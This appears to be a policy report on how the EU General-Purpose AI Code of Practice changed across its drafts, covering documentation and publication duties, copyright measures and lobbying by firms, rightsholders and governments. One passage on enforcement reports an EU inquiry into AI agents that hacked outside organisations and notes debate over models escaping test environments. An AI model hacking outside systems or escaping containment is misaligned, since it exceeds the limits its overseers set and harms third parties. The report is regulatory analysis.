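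The report answers such questions as a court might, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also compares the Measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for carrying out all three Measures, including the one with the example on retaliation, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

A checklist serves much of the purpose that the indicators for Commitment 14 would have served. Companies could comment on the indicators before deciding whether to sign the Code, but the checklist appeared more than a year after the final text and is not part of what they signed.

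## Who gets to see information about the models?

With the performance indicators gone, the AI Office depends more on what companies document and hand over. Some of that information also goes to downstream companies or the public. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the chairs shortened the documentation and limited publication to summaries, with exemptions. The AI Office lost less than others because the Act lets it demand more information. Researchers and the public have no such power, and downstream companies have a limited right to request information.

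### From a table to a form

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out its documentation rules in a table about seven pages long. For each item, the chairs marked whether it was for the AI Office and national authorities, downstream providers, or both. Regulators would receive their items only on request. Article 53(1)(a) of the Act contains the same limit, so it was not a later concession to companies.

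In March the chairs replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which they then revised for the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025). The table below shows the main changes.

| Information | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used in training | Consumption, energy mix, emissions, location and owner of the hardware | Consumption | Consumption |
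| Computation used in training | Amount; number and type of chips | Amount; training time by type of chip | The same for the AI Office; order of magnitude and a range of months for national authorities |
| Size of the training data | Number of data points and the share from each source | Number of data points | Number of data points, rounded more for national authorities |
| People who created or labelled data | Their organisations, number and location | Methods and resources used for labelling | Methods and resources used for labelling |
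| Parameters (the numbers a model learns) | Total, and how many are active when it runs | Total and a range | Total for the AI Office; a range for everyone else |
| Test results | All tests, for every model | Only for models with systemic risk | Only for models with systemic risk, in the safety chapter |

The cuts to energy disclosures follow the law closely. The Act's Annex XI, as the chairs summarised it in December, requires "known or estimated energy consumption", which covers neither emissions nor the location of the hardware. The cuts still matter to anyone who wants to know a model's carbon footprint, because electricity from coal causes far more emissions than the same amount from hydropower.

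The cut to test results is harder to explain this way. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's documentation to include the "testing process and the results of its evaluation", yet a provider of an ordinary model can now complete the whole Form without reporting any results. The chairs may have treated the detailed list in Annex XI as complete, since their December table cited the Article, not the Annex, as the basis for this item. The duty in the Act remains, and a provider that relies on the Form could miss it.

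The chairs also restricted how regulators can request information. From March, regulators had to state the legal basis and purpose of a request and could ask only for items "strictly necessary" for their task, and national authorities had to go through the AI Office. In the final text, Measure 1.2 loosens this slightly for the Office by dropping the word "strictly" and letting it ask for "any additional information" it needs. The introduction and the Form keep the stricter wording.

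The final text also lets companies discard old versions of the documentation sooner, because the ten-year retention period starts when a model goes on the market, not when it is withdrawn. If a company releases a model in 2026 and withdraws it in 2030, it can delete them in 2036. The March draft would have required it to keep them until 2040.

### What a downstream company receives

Suppose a small company wants to build software for Finnish hospitals on a general-purpose model. Under the December table, it would have received the exact number of parameters, a general description of the training data and the period in which the provider collected them. Under the final text, it receives a size range (15 to 50 billion parameters, for example), ticked boxes for the types and sources of data, and a description of how the provider cleaned them. Only regulators can see which subjects, regions and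 languages the data cover.

A company integrating a model can ask the provider, for example, whether the model was trained on medical texts in Finnish. The provider must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the company needs the information to integrate the model or to comply with the AI Act. The provider can still protect its trade secrets. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* only required providers to respond "in a timely manner".

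Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the final text, lists both the deadline and the stronger emphasis on confidentiality among the main changes since March. The chairs' deadline helps downstream companies, which want full answers quickly. The emphasis on confidentiality gives large developers more grounds for refusing to share details of their models with customers who may also be competitors.

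In March, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned workshops for downstream industry, and the deadline appeared in the next version of the Code. This is weak evidence that downstream companies got the deadline added, because the chairs did not say who had asked for it. Downstream companies and large developers both had an interest in the Form. The app developers' association ACT had asked for templates, and a standard form saves a large developer from answering the same question many times.

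### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft's April 2025 paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, contains the most detailed published request about the Form. Microsoft welcomed the transparency section's "stronger alignment" with the Act but objected that several of the remaining items were unnecessary or threatened trade secrets.

Two of Microsoft's requests failed. It asked that providers not have to describe how they generate synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) or report how much computation a model uses when it runs, but the final Form keeps both requirements. Microsoft had argued that the Act concerns only the computation used in development. In July the chairs added a footnote explaining that running a model is part of its "energy consumption" under Annex XI. The footnote looks like a reply to that objection, so the chairs probably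 considered it and disagreed.

Microsoft asked for the size of the training data to be given in ranges instead of exact numbers. The AI Office still gets the size to two significant figures, but national authorities now get it to only one. A company that trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) would report 15 trillion to the AI Office and could report 20 trillion to a national authority.

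Microsoft had more success with the items on harmful content and personal data. The March draft required providers to describe how they addressed "illegal or harmful content" and personal data in their training material. Microsoft replied that the Act refers only to detecting unsuitable data sources. The final Form combines the two items into one about detecting sources that are unsuitable given the model's intended uses. It covers personal data only where using them would be unlawful. There is moderate evidence that objections like Microsoft's caused this change. The request was specific, but the chairs had already used the Act's phrase as the heading for these items in March, so they could have fixed the mismatch between the heading and the items without help.

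The result on architecture is ambiguous. Microsoft wanted providers to describe the effects of their design choices rather than where their designs depart from the standard. The chairs removed the wording about departures from the standard, but the safety chapter still requires a "detailed description of the model's architecture", which could reveal just as much.

In the final Form and safety chapter, every item that Microsoft challenged is for regulators rather than downstream companies, so its paper can't explain why those companies receive less information about training data than in December.

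A paper from April also cannot explain cuts the chairs had made by March. The chairs gave no written reasons for those cuts. In its first survey, the AI Office had asked providers which transparency items would cost them most, so companies could easily have complained about emissions or labelling contractors, but it is unknown whether they did. For the energy items, the wording of the Act is the better-supported explanation.

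Civil society saw the March draft very differently from Microsoft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, complained that providers only had to disclose "contact details". That fairly describes what the documentation rules guaranteed the public, but the December version had not required providers to publish even that. All three texts only encourage providers to consider making the documentation public.

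### What the public can read

For models with systemic risk, the second draft went much further. It committed companies to publishing "at a minimum" their Framework and their Model Reports, or similar documents such as model cards. Suggested indicators set the deadlines for publication at 15 working days after sending a Framework to the AI Office and five days after a model's release.

This was already a concession to providers. The chairs wrote that they had revised the Commitment after providers called publishing Model Reports "overly burdensome" and beyond the requirements of the Act, which is strong evidence that the objections caused the easing. The providers' legal point was reasonable. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, but none of the duties in Article 55 involves publishing anything. The chairs answered that outsiders needed the information because the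 science of assessing these risks was still young.

According to Freshfields, the third draft expected all Signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and of each Model Report, redacted where appropriate. A summary of the Model Report had in effect been enough since December, when the chairs accepted model cards. The larger change was for the Framework, which companies had previously been expected to publish in full apart from redactions.

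The July text still let companies publish a summary instead of the full report, and Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), required even the summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The December draft had no such condition. A company can now argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not make anyone safer.

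The final text also exempts companies from publishing risk information about models that count as "similarly safe or safer", under the same test that exempts those models from outside evaluation. If a company updates its chatbot and the new model passes the test, the company doesn't have to have outside evaluators assess the risks or publish anything about them on its website. If all its models pass, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its Framework either.

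The rule on redactions became looser too. Under the December draft, a company could remove sensitive commercial information only if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the July text, it could remove such information to protect it, without weighing the public's interest. However, a published summary must now describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, whereas the December draft set no minimum content for a model card.

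There is little evidence about who caused the July changes. Microsoft didn't ask for less publication in its April paper. The most likely explanation is a legal objection, because the condition ties publication to the Act's duty to assess and mitigate risks, much as the chairs had tied the sharing of test methods to that duty in March. Providers had raised a legal objection in the first round of comments, but the AI Office's lawyers could also have raised it.

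The final text keeps some public transparency, although MEPs had protested about its "last-minute removal". They may have seen a version that removed it, or they may have thought that a duty with so many exceptions was effectively removed.

### What the AI Office can still demand

The AI Office can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order a company to take corrective measures (Article 93) and fine companies that break these rules (Article 101). Gao (2026) lists these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

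The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its power to do so took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Commission vice-president Virkkunen described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, including through physical security. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright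 rules. These included companies that had not published their training summary or had ignored informal questions.

Some of the requested information already appears in Signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports, but the requests add detail and also apply to companies that never signed the Code. A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

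In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, stated that the AI Office had sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August (security, external evaluation and monitoring), so these may be the August requests with two of the recipients now named. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, so the companies may have grounds to contest the investigation's scope.

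The cuts to the Form also matter less because the AI Office can still request information that was removed, such as where a company trained its model. However, a request works best if the company has kept the information, and the Form determines much of what companies routinely keep. A company can probably find out years later which data centre it used, but it may be unable to work out how many people labelled its data for a contractor that has since closed.

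Gao reports that, as part of enforcement, the AI Office also opened a channel where downstream companies can complain if a provider's documentation is inadequate. The hospital software company can use it when the 14 days run out.

The public gained much less access to information. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in a company's answers, and Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv in August which companies had received the requests.

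## How were the copyright measures rewritten, and who gained?

EU law lets authors and publishers forbid companies from copying their works to train AI, but they can rarely tell whether a company has obeyed, so they wanted companies to publish more information. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the two chairs responsible for copyright, had to turn this right to refuse into instructions for model providers. Providers gained the most from the March 2025 rewrite. In July rightsholders won back several points but lost the rule on datasets that providers obtain from others.

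### The rule on text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to analyse large amounts of material, which usually involves copying it first. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows such copying without permission if the works are lawfully accessible and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine them. AI companies rely on this exception, although some rightsholders doubt that it covers AI training. The AI Act requires a provider's copyright policy to respect these reservations, also known as opt-outs.

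The best-known way to opt out online is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of the site to leave alone.

### Four versions of the measures

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | "Reasonable" checks before signing a contract | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances, test them or sample the data | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers followed robots.txt | No measure |
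| Lawful access | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | When crawling, don't bypass paywalls or similar barriers | The same |
| Piracy websites | "Reasonable measures" to exclude them | "Reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude widely known ones | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude those recognised by courts or authorities | Exclude those recognised by courts or authorities |
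| robots.txt | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts", depending on the company's size | "Best efforts" for standardised or widely agreed methods | Comply with standardised or widely agreed methods |
| Summary of the copyright policy | No specific duty | Publish | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Information on crawlers and opt-outs | Publish | Publish | "Reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain it | Publish, with automatic notice of updates |
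| Infringing outputs | "Reasonable" measures, including for customers' products | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that causes repeated infringement | "Appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards |
| Infringing uses | No specific duty | Prohibit them in the terms of use | The same, except for open-source models | The same, but open-source models carry a warning |
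| Complaints | Encouraged | Accept complaints about the use of works; small companies exempt | Accept complaints about breaches of the Code | The same, and act on them |

The chairs reduced the copyright measures from eleven in the second draft to six in the third, mostly by merging them. In their introductory note to the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they match every old measure to a new one but give no reasons for the changes in substance. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), has five measures because the chairs deleted the one on third-party datasets.

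### What the companies asked for

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, BusinessEurope, a lobby group for European business federations, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because the rules affected the data collection that models depend on. A non-profit representative told the investigators that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

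Technology companies were most concerned about the checks on third-party datasets and the duty to ensure lawful access. In their confidential papers, Google and Microsoft argued that these measures would make them prove they had complied, and would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright cases.

The point about proof of compliance was fair. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included performance indicators that called for all but small companies to document their dataset assessments and their steps to ensure lawful access. But the claim about the burden of proof was exaggerated, because records a company keeps for the AI Office don't change what an author has to prove in court. Authors already saw the burden as theirs. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told the investigators that companies had used writers' works without asking, "and now we have to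 prove they used it".

Technology associations had more objections. Culture Action Europe's *The copyright trap*, an article by a network of cultural organisations, reports that the associations also opposed the ban on infringing uses and a passage meant to protect websites' search rankings. They mainly argued that the Code should clarify existing law and not add to it. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a press release from the day the second draft appeared, CCIA Europe likewise complained of "far-reaching copyright measures" beyond the Act's scope.

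Providers also objected to the measure on overfitting, which here means that a model copies its training material too closely instead of learning general patterns from it. They said that the term was too vague and that some overfitting was necessary for a model to work well.

### Rightsholders and open-knowledge groups

On 27 January 2025, fifteen rightsholder organisations told Commission vice-president Virkkunen in a letter that the second draft had moved further from the Act's aims. The independent music companies' association IMPALA (2025) published the letter, and Euronews reported that the signatories thought the draft contradicted copyright law. In CEPIC's *Supporting Transparency and Copyright in AI*, one signatory objected that providers would have to make only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access. Authors' and performers' organisations also saw steps backwards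 on transparency, in a separate letter sent on 17 February and published by European Visual Artists (2025).

Rightsholders wanted providers to document lawful access. They objected to exempting small companies from the indicators, since many of the busiest data scrapers are small. They also wanted the Code to recognise opt-outs in a website's terms and in the metadata attached to a photo or song. Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted companies to disclose every title they used for training.

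COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, and Open Future, which promotes open access to knowledge, supported some of these demands. *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (COMMUNIA, 2024) agreed that robots.txt was inadequate because site owners can't use it to ask all AI crawlers to stay away while admitting crawlers with other purposes. It is also useless to people who don't control the site where their work appears, such as songwriters whose music is on a streaming service.

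The two camps disagreed about lawful access and model outputs. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) argued that the directive may only forbid getting works by illegal means, whereas the Code would make companies ensure that their access was lawful. It also pointed out that an output can resemble a protected work without infringing copyright, for instance because it is a parody or copies only an artist's style, so rules against similarity could restrict lawful uses. COMMUNIA wanted the overfitting measure and the ban on infringing uses removed because it read Article 53(1)(c) as covering a model's inputs, not its outputs.

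At the working group meeting on the second draft, rightsholders and other participants objected to the sentence on lawful access for opposite reasons. Rightsholders argued that "reasonable and proportionate efforts" weakened a condition that the law makes absolute. Others feared that it would narrow the exception for people who mine data. The copyright chairs could resolve both objections by dropping the phrase, but replacing it would not satisfy both groups.

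Economists at the think tank Bruegel differed from both camps, arguing that the Code offered no workable way to license works on a large scale, because a developer can't negotiate with millions of rightsholders and start-ups can't afford the fees. Stricter opt-outs, they warned, could then leave companies with biased training data and weaken competition. Their objection applies to the opt-out system as a whole, which a voluntary code could not have replaced.

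### Did firm duties become "reasonable efforts"?

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the third draft conceded many of the technology companies' copyright demands. In its two examples, due diligence on third-party datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a prohibition on infringing uses became reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of infringing output.

The second example is wrong because it compares two different measures. The ban on infringing uses was Measure 2.10 in the second draft and became point (b) of Measure I.2.5 in the third. The "reasonable efforts" wording is in point (a), which replaced Measure 2.9 on overfitting. The third draft, in March, changed the ban only by exempting open-source models, whose licences can't restrict what people do with them. A customer who used a closed model to infringe copyright would have broken the provider's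 terms under both drafts.

The example of third-party datasets is better, though still misleading about the wording. The second draft contained a plain commitment to carry out due diligence, but the measure's heading began "Make reasonable efforts", and the same qualification applied to each step the measure described. The change in March was to how much the company had to find out.

The qualifications were common before March. Five of the second draft's eleven measures were limited to "reasonable and proportionate" efforts or measures, or to "best efforts". These covered third-party datasets, lawful access, piracy websites, opt-outs other than robots.txt, and overfitting. Part of a sixth was limited to "reasonable measures" to help rightsholders obtain information. Some of this language was in the first draft too. The duties to follow robots.txt and to ban infringing uses had no such qualification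 in the second or third draft.

The first draft committed companies "to ensure that they have lawful access" to protected content, but the second, in December, committed them only to make efforts to ensure it. Wolters Kluwer's summary, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, obscures this change by stating that the second draft required providers to ensure lawful access, which describes the first draft better.

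The chairs loosened two other duties in December. The first draft required companies with search engines to ensure that websites blocking crawlers through robots.txt didn't become harder to find in their search results. This matters to a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of Google's models but not out of Google Search. The second draft only "encouraged" companies to prevent this. It also made it voluntary for larger companies to join talks on opt-out standards if the Commission invited them, which the first draft had committed them to do. Search companies had an obvious interest in the first change, but the copyright section doesn't explain its changes, so it's unclear who asked for either.

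The second draft, from December, also tightened some measures. It added the ban on infringing uses and the published policy summary, expanded the dataset checks, and made complaint handling, previously only encouraged, a commitment for larger companies. But it dropped a passage that encouraged companies to make their customers promise to prevent repeated copying. COMMUNIA reports that several providers and civil society groups at a working group meeting had opposed the whole sub-measure containing that passage. This is moderate evidence that their shared objection led to the cut.

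### The real losses in March

The third draft removed most of the rule on third-party datasets. Suppose a company gets a collection of news articles from a data broker. Under the second draft, it would have sought assurances about the articles' copyright status, lawful access and the limits of the mining exception, considered whether those assurances were plausible, and checked random samples if it didn't get good ones. Under the third draft, it would have had to find out only whether the articles came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, perhaps by reading the broker's website. If the broker had obeyed robots.txt but bypassed a paywall, the company could have met its commitment without learning about the bypass.

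There is moderate evidence that objections like Google's and Microsoft's caused this change. Both companies had objected to this specific measure, and the next draft narrowed it. COMMUNIA, by contrast, had considered the second draft's separate treatment of private and public datasets an improvement.

Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the March draft also narrowed the grounds for complaint. Previously, a novelist could have complained that a company had trained a model on her book without permission. Under the March draft, she would have had to complain that the company had broken a commitment in the Code, for instance by ignoring robots.txt, and she would have had trouble finding that out. But the draft also removed the exemption for small companies, which gave rightsholders wider coverage.

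The third draft only encouraged companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which had previously been a duty. It also replaced the duty to publish information about crawlers with "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain it, and gave publication as one example. A company could therefore have answered individual enquiries and published nothing. Even so, the rightsholders' *Joint statement on the third draft*, published by STM, overstates the change when it says that the draft entirely removed transparency about opt-outs.

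COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) blames AI companies for the loss of publication duties. Its best support comes from a separate consultation on the AI Office's template for summarising training data, in which providers opposed disclosing any of the domain names they had scraped. Because that consultation concerned a different document, it is weak evidence of why the Code changed.

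The change to lawful access is harder to classify as a loss. The chairs replaced companies' commitment to try to ensure lawful access with a firm promise not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls. The new promise is easier to check but covers less, because a company could have kept it and still copied an illegal copy from an open website with no paywall. Providers and COMMUNIA had objected to the old wording, and COMMUNIA welcomed the new rule. There is moderate evidence that the broad criticism led the chairs to replace the old measure, but the new one suited rightsholders least.

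The piracy rule was supposed to catch illegal copies like that one. The first draft pointed companies to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA objected that the list only repeats stakeholders' allegations and has no legal effect, and the second draft dropped the reference. The evidence that COMMUNIA's objection contributed to this change is moderate. The point was specific, but a lawyer at the AI Office could have made it just as easily.

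In March the chairs replaced "widely known" piracy sites with those that European courts or public authorities recognise as such, so companies would have known exactly which sites to avoid. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish alliance of rightsholders, warned in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that court cases take so long that the measure would miss most pirate sites. Its claim that the measure "allows" companies to scrape those sites is wrong in law, because the Code can't authorise infringement. But the measure no longer covered notorious sites that had no ruling against them.

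In the measure on outputs, the chairs replaced "overfitting" with memorisation that "repeatedly" produces infringing copies. Providers had called the old term vague, and COMMUNIA had warned about lawful uses, so there is moderate evidence that they jointly influenced the change. The chairs also changed the duty from "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts", which lawyers usually consider less demanding. This is the only place where the text exactly matches Corporate Europe Observatory's description of best efforts becoming reasonable efforts.

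Rightsholders did get one small change in the third draft, in March. They had called for the Code to mention asset-based metadata, an opt-out attached to the file rather than the website, and the draft included that phrase among its examples of opt-outs. This is moderate evidence that the request had an effect.

### What rightsholders recovered in July

At the end of March, a large coalition of rightsholders said that having no code would be better than the third draft. According to Fortune (2025), the coalition included the international federations of film producers' associations, the recording industry and journalists, and Europe's book publishers. In their joint statement, they objected to the phrase "reasonable efforts", which appeared in several places, the weak treatment of opt-outs other than robots.txt, and a complaints mechanism that didn't require companies to act on complaints.

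The final chapter contains neither "reasonable efforts" nor "best efforts". It brought several specific gains:

- Companies must exclude recognised piracy sites from their crawling. The chairs also deleted the condition that a site have no substantial legitimate uses, so one with some lawful content can no longer escape on that ground.
- They must comply with other machine-readable opt-outs that meet certain conditions, not merely try to.
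- They must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.
- They must publish information about their crawlers and how they respect opt-outs, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic updates.

The duty to act on complaints most closely matches the rightsholders' statement, because it adds exactly what they said was missing. The evidence that they influenced it is moderate, since the chairs published no reason for the change. The evidence is also moderate for the piracy rule. Lawyers could have prompted that change too, but rightsholders had specifically complained about the rule's "reasonable efforts" wording.

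The stronger rule on opt-outs has a better-documented history. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the copyright chair insisted throughout the drafting that companies could fully commit only to robots.txt, because it was the only existing international standard. COMMUNIA and rightsholders replied that the Code should also bind companies to standards that emerged later. The final wording covers later standards but keeps much of the chair's principle. A method counts if a European or international standards body has adopted it, or if rightsholders widely use it and it has been generally agreed on in an EU-level process that includes AI providers.

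COMMUNIA writes that the experts "finally answered our calls", but rightsholders had called for much the same thing, and there is moderate evidence that the two groups jointly influenced the change. A legal explanation is also plausible. Slaughter and May had pointed out that the directive's duty to respect opt-outs is absolute, so a commitment to best efforts would not have protected a company from liability.

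The conditions limit the gain. Until a standards body adopts a method, AI companies have a say in whether it becomes binding, because it must be agreed in a process they take part in. An opt-out in ordinary language on a website isn't enough under the Code, although Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) reports that a German court had read the legal rule broadly enough to include one. The chapter says rightsholders may still opt out in any appropriate manner, so a company could follow the Code and still lose in court.

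One of the July gains was a restored duty to publish crawler information. Peukert and Castets-Renard changed "for example by making public such information" to "by making public such information", which turned an option back into a duty. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* also lists publication of crawler information among the commitments. COMMUNIA overlooks this change when it says that the final text left behind all public disclosure commitments, but it is right that the summary of the copyright policy remained voluntary.

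The rule on outputs also became stricter, apparently because of the chairs' own legal reasoning. COMMUNIA reports that at the last plenary, the copyright chair said they were reconsidering the measure because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. The final text instead requires safeguards to prevent a model from reproducing protected training material "in an infringing manner". It also drops the word "repeatedly", so the safeguards have to address single infringements too. This version leaves room for parody and other lawful copying, as COMMUNIA wanted. But one obvious safeguard is a filter that blocks suspicious outputs, and COMMUNIA had opposed filters since the first draft because they can't easily distinguish a parody from an illegal copy.

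In the final recitals, the chairs also restored an acknowledgment that copyright is "based on prior consent" unless an exception applies. The second draft had included a similar statement, but the third draft's copyright recitals had not. In their March statement, rightsholders had asked for the Code to encourage companies to seek permission before using works. The acknowledgment creates no new duty, but it answers the worry that companies would treat the Code as a substitute for copyright law.

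Governments may have contributed to these gains. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a post by the scientific publishers' association STM, says that several governments, including Spain's, called for a comprehensive revision of the third draft. It doesn't say which copyright provisions they wanted to change, so the evidence that they influenced any of these provisions is weak. Rightsholders had a more direct way to influence the text, because Peukert met with music and scientific publishers about the third draft.

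Companies' reactions support the view that the last round of drafting went against them on copyright. CCIA Europe thought the rules on complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Google signed the Code but still worried about "departures from EU copyright law", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. But both had reason to keep complaining, since the AI Office could still review the Code.

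### What the final text leaves out

Rightsholders wanted stronger checks on third-party datasets, but the chairs deleted the measure on them. COMMUNIA reports that the copyright chair said they were considering deletion because all categories of stakeholders had criticised the measure. This is strong evidence that the criticism contributed to the deletion. But not every critic wanted the measure removed. The coalition had complained that the March version watered down due diligence, so deletion gave rightsholders less than the text they had rejected. Companies that buy or download ready-made datasets benefited.

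William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says the copyright chapter has sharper obligations and "an important blind spot". According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, the firm argues that unlawful material can now enter training data unnoticed through third parties. The final text does state that copyright law, including opt-outs, still applies to works that third parties crawled. That preserves a rightsholder's claim, but it doesn't give the company training the model any specific step to take beforehand.

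The gap also covers material that a company collects itself without crawling the web. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) points out that the third draft's rules on piracy and opt-outs applied only to "crawling the World Wide Web". Its example is Meta, which had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download large collections that included pirated books. This isn't web crawling, so the piracy rule would not have applied. Open Future thought the effect was probably unintended, and COMMUNIA asked the chairs to extend the measures beyond crawling. The chairs kept the limit in July. There is no public explanation for this, and Article 53(1)(c) of the Act does not distinguish crawling from other ways of collecting material.

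The four texts would treat a company that downloaded pirated books over BitTorrent very differently. The first draft required lawful access for all text and data mining, so the download would have broken a specific commitment. Under the second, the company would have had to argue, absurdly, that it had made reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access. The third draft's measure for material that companies hadn't crawled themselves concerned the crawlers used to collect it, which have little relevance to pirated e-books. The final text has no specific measure for such a download. The company must still have a policy to comply with copyright law and carry it out, so the AI Office could object on that general ground, and publishers could sue.

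Some smaller requests also failed. The Code doesn't require companies to preserve opt-out metadata as files pass through their systems, which rightsholders had considered essential for photos and music. It also doesn't specify whether a company must stop using a work in new models if the author opts out after the company has collected it. COMMUNIA had raised this in its response to the first draft and proposed a compromise in which the company would leave the work out of future training but wouldn't have to remove it from finished models.

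Rightsholders had also asked the chairs to state that the Act's copyright duties apply wherever a company trains its model. The second draft repeated this point from the Act's preamble. The final copyright chapter omits it, though the preamble still contains it.

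## What did governments and refusals to sign change?

The chairs finished the Code, including its copyright chapter, under political pressure that mostly had little to do with individual measures. Between February and July 2025, Meta said it would not sign the draft at the time, the US government wanted the AI Act itself paused, and the heads of large European companies also asked for a pause. Over the same months, the Code became easier on providers in some places and stricter in others. The evidence that a government or a threatened refusal caused any particular change is mostly weak, partly because the demands were general.

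### Who wanted what

| Date in 2025 | Who | Demand or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Meta | Would not sign the second draft as it stood |
| February | Google | Rules on copyright and third-party testing go too far |
| February | US Vice President JD Vance | Regulation should foster AI, not strangle it |
| April | European digital associations | A "balanced, effective and pragmatic" Code |
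| April | US Mission to the EU | Pause the Act, or at least correct the Code |
| April | Spain's culture minister | Stronger copyright duties |
| Early July | 44 large European companies | Pause the rules for two years |

Meta's refusal in February was conditional. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, said that "as it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). A third draft was due within weeks, so he was leaving room to negotiate. Nemitz and Oueslati leave out the condition when they write that Meta announced in February that it would not sign. Kaplan also called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models (Agence Europe, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*).

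A Google executive told Politico that month that the requirements on copyright and third-party testing went too far, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Herald. The same report quotes Kaplan as saying that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies. In his speech at the Paris AI summit, which Chatham House quotes, Vance attacked European AI regulation in general and said nothing the chairs could have written into a measure.

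The US Mission's letter was the most direct intervention by a government. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 25 April 2025) reported that the Mission had sent the letter to the Commission and several European governments, and that it opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Other accounts differ. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says the Mission insisted on withdrawal, while STM says the letter acknowledged improvements and urged more flexibility and less prescriptive rules. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* probably explains the difference. It reported that the Americans wanted the Act's implementation paused or, failing that, the Code's flaws addressed.

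Some on the drafting side may have welcomed the letter. According to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, a leading AI scientist thought the drafters should treat it as suggestions for improving the Code.

European industry lobbied governments as well as the Commission. Digital associations addressed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025) to both. Kaplan's post, reproduced by TipRanks, names Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP among the 44 companies behind the July letter, which went further and asked to "Stop the Clock". The Commission declined to delay the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The AI Board and the providers had already met about the final Code, so the letter probably came too late to affect its wording.

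By contrast, Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, asked two commissioners to revise the third draft because it reduced providers' obligations to "mere 'reasonable efforts'", according to the Spanish government's *Urtasun urges the European Commission to revise the Artificial Intelligence Code* (La Moncloa, 2025). The final copyright chapter no longer contains the phrase "reasonable efforts".

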